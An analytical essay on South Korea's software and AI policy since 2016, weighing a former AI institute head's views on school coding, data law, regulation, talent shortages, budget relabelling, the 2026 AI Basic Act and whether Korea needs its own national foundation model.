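In slides from April 2019, when he still ran AIRI, Kim counted compulsory software classes in schools and the software-centred universities as successes of Korea's IT policy. He listed five failures: excessive protection of personal data, dependence on official digital certificates and ActiveX, state intervention in developers' pay, the promotion of standards used only in Korea, and grants for universities that open new departments. Most of these policies predate the AlphaGo shock and concern software in general, which is consistent with Kim's view that AI is software.

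### Teaching everyone to program

When Kim called the school classes a success, they had barely begun. They became compulsory in middle schools in 2018, with at least 34 hours over a pupil's whole time at the school, and in primary schools in 2019, with at least 17. But a few years later, in the interview for SPRi's magazine, Kim said that schools had started the classes but were not teaching them properly, and he regretted not having pushed for a law to support them.

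The main obstacle was a shortage of teachers. Pupil numbers are falling, so there is resistance to hiring more staff for one subject, and the government preferred to retrain teachers of other subjects. Kim proposed hiring developers who had taken a career break, or computing graduates of two-year colleges, after some training in education. He had a stake in the idea, since he was by then president of one such college, Incheon Jaeneung University, but it would have put people in classrooms faster than retraining. The government has since doubled the subject's minimum teaching hours, starting in 2025, which makes the shortage more pressing.

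Kim concluded that a successful IT policy has to be part of a plan for the country's future and extend beyond the IT ministry. The problems with school programming classes support his conclusion, since a technology ministry can promote programming but does not hire teachers.

Kim planned the software-centred universities programme, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He is proudest that it brought basic computing and coding to students of every subject. It may also have helped universities to teach the growing number of computer science students, but it probably did little to attract them. Kim's slides show that at KAIST, where students choose their major after they arrive, 42 chose computer science in 2009, 90 in 2015 and 160 in 2018. The biggest jump, from 90 to 138, came in 2016, the year of AlphaGo. The subject was also booming abroad, and at Stanford 44% of engineering students were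 in computer science in 2018.

AI has also changed the purpose of coding classes. In his March 2026 lecture, Kim said that AI already writes routine code dozens of times faster than people, and that employers want designers who can check the code and turn it into something of business value. He recommended setting problems without a model answer and grading students on their reasoning. The classes are still useful because people who cannot read code will struggle to check it, but hours spent practising syntax are harder to justify than they were in 2019.

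### Rules made for Korea alone

Kim concluded from the failures that Korea should follow global standards and adapt quickly. The digital certificates are the clearest example. To bank or shop online, Koreans needed a file, issued by an officially accredited body, that proved their identity. Websites handled the file through ActiveX, a Microsoft technology for running extra programs inside Internet Explorer, which other browsers did not support. This Korean security rule tied the whole country to one American company's browser and made people used to installing whatever software websites required. The government stopped requiring the certificates for online shopping in 2014, and they lost their special legal status in December 2020.

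Kim calls the wider problem a "Galápagos ecosystem", after the islands where species evolved in isolation. He gives no example on his slide, but WIPI, a Korean software platform for mobile phones, would be a good one. From 2005 to 2009, phones sold in Korea had to include it, a requirement that helped keep the iPhone out until late 2009.

The slide is equally brief about developers' pay. Kim probably means the way public buyers priced software. They multiplied the number of developers by a published standard wage for each person's grade, which was based on qualifications and years of experience. A company that did the job with half the people could expect half the money. The government abolished the grades in 2012, but an industry association still publishes average wages for pricing contracts, so this rule has changed less than the one on certificates.

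In his keynote at SPRi's conference in October 2019, Kim complained that the law defined personal information very broadly, stopped organisations from sharing it and exposed chief executives to criminal punishment. He wanted companies to be free to use the data once they had removed whatever identified people. Amendments to three data laws had been stuck in the National Assembly for more than half a year, and on one of his slides he told the Assembly to pass them. It did so in January 2020. Since August 2020, organisations have been able to use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers, for statistics and research without each person's consent.

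The old law may not have been the only obstacle. Kim Ju-hee (2017), in *Kingdon의 다중흐름모형을 활용한 연구개발 정책혁신 과정 분석*, studied how the national research projects of August 2016 got their budgets. One was a 506 billion won project in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a patient's genes and records. Reviewers warned that it might break privacy and bioethics laws, and an expert she interviewed thought it was very unlikely to work because the public had never agreed to that use of its data. People may still refuse to take part even if a looser law removes the legal risk.

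Some data also loses its value if nobody can be identified from it. In its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Government of the Republic of Korea planned to let companies use 90 million items of facial data held by the justice ministry to develop an airport identification system. A face that a computer can recognise is not anonymous, so Kim's remedy would not work there. The government instead offered a secure, separate space for the work, which guards against leaks but does not obtain the travellers' consent.

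### The "kingdom of regulation"

Kim also criticized regulation outside data. He called Korea a "kingdom of regulation" and claimed that 40.9% of the business models of the world's 100 best-funded start-ups could not operate there. A share of 100 companies would be a whole-number percentage, so the figure is probably the blocked companies' share of the total investment, and a few very large companies could account for most of it. Kim's slide used the example of Uber, which had attracted enormous investment and had withdrawn its private-car service from Korea in 2015. If the figure does measure investment, it is good evidence that Korea had shut out some very large businesses, but it does not establish that two in five of the start-ups were blocked.

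Seven years later, Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs an association for AI ethics, told the online newspaper Pressian that Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China does. He wanted a central body to think about safety. His view is compatible with Kim's, because Kim objected to rules on things like taxis, medicine and personal data, which can forbid a business that would use AI even when the rules on AI itself are light.

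Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers companies that develop AI or offer services based on it. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it sets transparency and safety duties for generative AI, very powerful AI and "high-impact" AI, and the government can impose fines and order corrections. Yang Seung-yeop, in a social policy journal, describes the Act as a mixture of the European approach, which stresses basic rights, and the American one, which promotes industry, with more weight on industry. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) found problems in putting the law into practice. Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition politician, wants a review every year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*.

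A yearly review would suit Kim's advice to adapt quickly. But he did not mention such a review, the AI budget or the plan for a national model in his March 2026 lecture, two months after the Act took effect, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on any of them.

### Too few computer scientists

Kim thought that Korea's computer specialists were too few and not good enough. He cited Seoul National University, the country's most prestigious, whose computer science department could admit 90 students in 1999 but only 55 by 2019. KAIST's students could follow the demand into computer science, but students in Seoul could not, because a law caps student numbers in and around the capital. A department there can usually grow only if another shrinks, and professors rarely offer to shrink their own.

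Kim also pointed out that Korea had about 1% of the world's AI specialists. That is more than its share of the world's population, about 0.7%, but less than its share of the world's output, nearly 2%, and the country wanted to compete with the leaders. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post in 2017 that Korea had not trained many people to compete, and that the number of engineers able to develop software had fallen for more than ten years and had only recently begun to recover.

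The government responded partly by creating new institutions. At the October 2019 conference, Lee Seong-whan, a professor in Korea University's AI department, described the AI graduate schools that had just opened at three universities, with up to 19 billion won each over ten years. Kim had already voiced doubts in April, noting on one slide that what Koreans called MIT's "AI graduate school" was really a College of Computing. He wanted education grounded in computing that also included the humanities and social sciences. In the later interview, he regretted that some professors and officials treated AI as separate from software and built separate organisations for it, even though the same developers make both.

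Like AIRI, a new school has to recruit from a small pool of specialists. If grants depend on opening something new, a university also has a reason to neglect a good department that only needs more places. But an established department cannot expand under a quota, and a new school may be the only way to get more students and posts. Kim's objection would be stronger if the state had been willing to enlarge the old departments. The National Strategy offered to let universities create new high-tech majors or expand existing ones.

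Kim also adopted the new label. He ended his April slides by proposing that SPRi merge with related institutes and become an "AI policy research institute".

### Did the money follow the label?

The suspicion that people label their existing work "AI" goes back to 2016. The usual evidence is one sentence about relabelled projects in a paper by Lee Dong-wook. Lee doesn't name or count any of these projects, because his subject was how to spend the money.

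According to Kim Ju-hee's study, when Park Geun-hye asked for national projects, ministries submitted ones they had already been planning, and the government chose from those. Kim Ju-hee found that the five projects meant to create new industries overlapped with research the state already funded, and one interviewee said they included work that companies should have done themselves. The experts on a panel disagreed about which of the five deserved a full review, so all five received one. The reviews took about four months instead of the usual six.

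The label gave the AI project priority but did not secure all the money the ministry had requested, which was 768 billion won from 2017 to 2026. Reviewers found the project's technical targets unclear and its costs poorly justified, and it shrank sharply. For 2017 it received 9 billion won, less than an eighth of an even yearly share of the original request.

Relabelling was not always deceptive, either. One interviewee said the state had funded AI research adequately for years under narrow technical names that nobody recognised as AI. Calling that research AI in 2016 would have been accurate, but would not have added to it.

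Kim Ju-hee interviewed fewer than ten people. She and Lee Dong-wook both worked at KISTEP, which carried out the reviews and which her account presents fairly favourably. Their evidence is enough to show that much of the 2016 programme came from existing plans, but nobody has measured how much of the money went to projects that were AI in name only.

### Why do AI at all?

Kim thought Korea should decide what it wanted from AI before spending more. In April 2019 he asked whether Korea meant AI to be a science or an industrial technology, and whether it should concentrate on basic research, applications or products. In October he added possible aims: solving Korea's own problems, making money, or contributing to humanity.

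As an example, Kim suggested that Gwangju, a south-western city with little industry, could build an AI service for old people with dementia. The city already had a group of patients whom researchers were following over time. It could collect more data from volunteers in daily life, allow doctors to treat patients remotely, and later sell the service across Korea and abroad. Kim thought that start-ups there needed money less than they needed "sandboxes", which temporarily exempt a company from the usual rules so that it can use data or try out a service.

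The National Strategy for AI followed two months later. It agreed with Kim on many points:

| | Kim in 2019 | National Strategy for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data | pass the three data laws at once | the same, by the end of 2019 |
| Computing power | urgent help for universities | support for 800 organisations in 2020, up from 200 |
| Regulation | exemptions matter more than money | "approve first, regulate later" |
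| Gwangju | one service, for dementia | a 394 billion won cluster for cars, energy and healthcare |
| Purpose | choose what Korea needs and does well | 100 tasks across the government |

The computing support was more limited than it looks. In 2019 each organisation got 20 teraflops (20 trillion calculations a second), about what one or two good graphics chips could deliver at the time. That was enough for a student project but far too little to train a large model.

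The bigger difference is over purpose. The strategy proposed building on Korean strengths, especially memory chips and manufacturing. But it listed 100 tasks and did not make the choice Kim asked for. This is understandable, since every ministry had to sign the document and wanted its own work in it. Many of the goals for 2030 were positions in a ranking, such as third in the world for digital competitiveness and among the top ten for quality of life.

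President Lee Jae-myung's government also made a ranking its goal. It wants Korea to become one of the top three AI powers and to develop its own AI, as Yoon Ki-young, who teaches futures studies, wrote in SPRi's magazine in October 2025. The 2020 budget for data, networks and AI together was 1.7 trillion won, whereas the science ministry alone has 9.4 trillion for AI in 2027. Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야* that a panel of experts judged the government's first year favourably but said that the gains had gone mostly to big companies and memory chips and should now reach smaller firms. Kim had made a similar point in the magazine interview, saying that Naver, Kakao, LG and Samsung used AI well while traditional and mid-sized companies had hardly started.

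### A national model

Kim's advice to use global standards and open tools assumes that foreigners will keep sharing. He saw this weakness as early as October 2019, when he described "base models", which a developer trains with large amounts of data and computing power and which others can then adapt cheaply to particular jobs. Countries and companies were competing to build these models, and nationalism was already leading the owners of the strongest ones to withhold them. Kim asked whether "AI nationalism" might damage the open sharing on which AI research depended, but he did not answer the question.

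His 2026 lecture was more relaxed. He said open-source software and the cloud had lowered the barriers, and intelligence would flow like electricity. But three months later, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic. The former lawmaker Kim Kyung-jin (2026) writes in *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* that Korea's internet security agency and several Korean chip and telecoms companies lost access overnight. They had been using Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in software. They got access back after 18 days.

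The government had already started a contest to build a Korean foundation model, the current name for what Kim called a base model, with more than 200 billion won of public money for the winners. It wanted to offer the world an alternative to American and Chinese models and to keep sensitive data in the country. Herald Business reported early in 2026 that Naver Cloud and the game company NC's AI firm were already out of the contest.

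After June the argument shifted to the risk of losing supply. In *강민구 변호사 'AI, 그 길을 묻다' 출간…“AI는 국가 생존 걸린 전략자산*, Kang Min-koo, a lawyer and former judge, told Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026) that the United States now treats the best AI almost like nuclear weapons and could cut off other countries at any time, so Korea needs at least a minimal AI capability of its own. Kim Kyung-jin wants Korea to go further. He notes that four American companies planned to invest a combined $725 billion or so in 2026, an average of about 27 times the ministry's 9.4 trillion won. He therefore proposes a joint company in which the state and private firms would pool money, chips, data and staff to build a single frontier model. Each firm could use the computers in proportion to its stake, with a share reserved for defence.

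Chips may be less of a problem than the budget suggests. The government has 35,000 and plans to have 50,000 by 2028. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon has said that 10,000 of a recent type in one place would be enough to attempt a model like Mythos. The country's chips are scattered among telecoms operators, internet companies and research institutes, and getting rival owners to pool them is the same difficulty AIRI faced ten years earlier. A guaranteed share of the computers is a better incentive than AIRI's founders had, but a company would still have to help build a model that its competitors can also use.

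Other Koreans doubt that the country should try. Ahn Cheol-soo prefers specialised AI in fields where Korea is strong. The head of the Choi Jong-hyun Academy, a research foundation, told Digital Today that AI sovereignty means deciding what the nation must control and where it can cooperate, and does not require making everything at home. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and co-author of a report that KAIST (2026) presented in January, warns that countries such as Korea will "soon likely face insurmountable barriers" to building frontier AI alone, and advises them to work together.

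Bengio's warning concerns the most capable models, but less capable ones can meet much of Korea's need. For those uses, open models offer some of the protection Kang wants. The June controls worked because Korean users reached Anthropic's models over the internet, on computers they did not control. A model that a Korean company downloads and runs on its own machines keeps working whatever Washington decides. Its foreign developer can still refuse to release the next version, which would leave the model to fall behind gradually, and Korea needs enough chips and engineers of its own to run and improve it.

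The security agency wanted the best available tool for finding flaws, so open models would not have replaced Mythos 5. A Korean model would have to be nearly as good to help the agency, and a weaker one would mostly duplicate the open models anyone can download. The case for a national model is therefore strongest in defence and computer security, where losing access for even 18 days could be serious, and weakest for everyday services. That purpose is narrower than becoming one of the top three AI powers, and closer to the kind of answer Kim was asking for in 2019.
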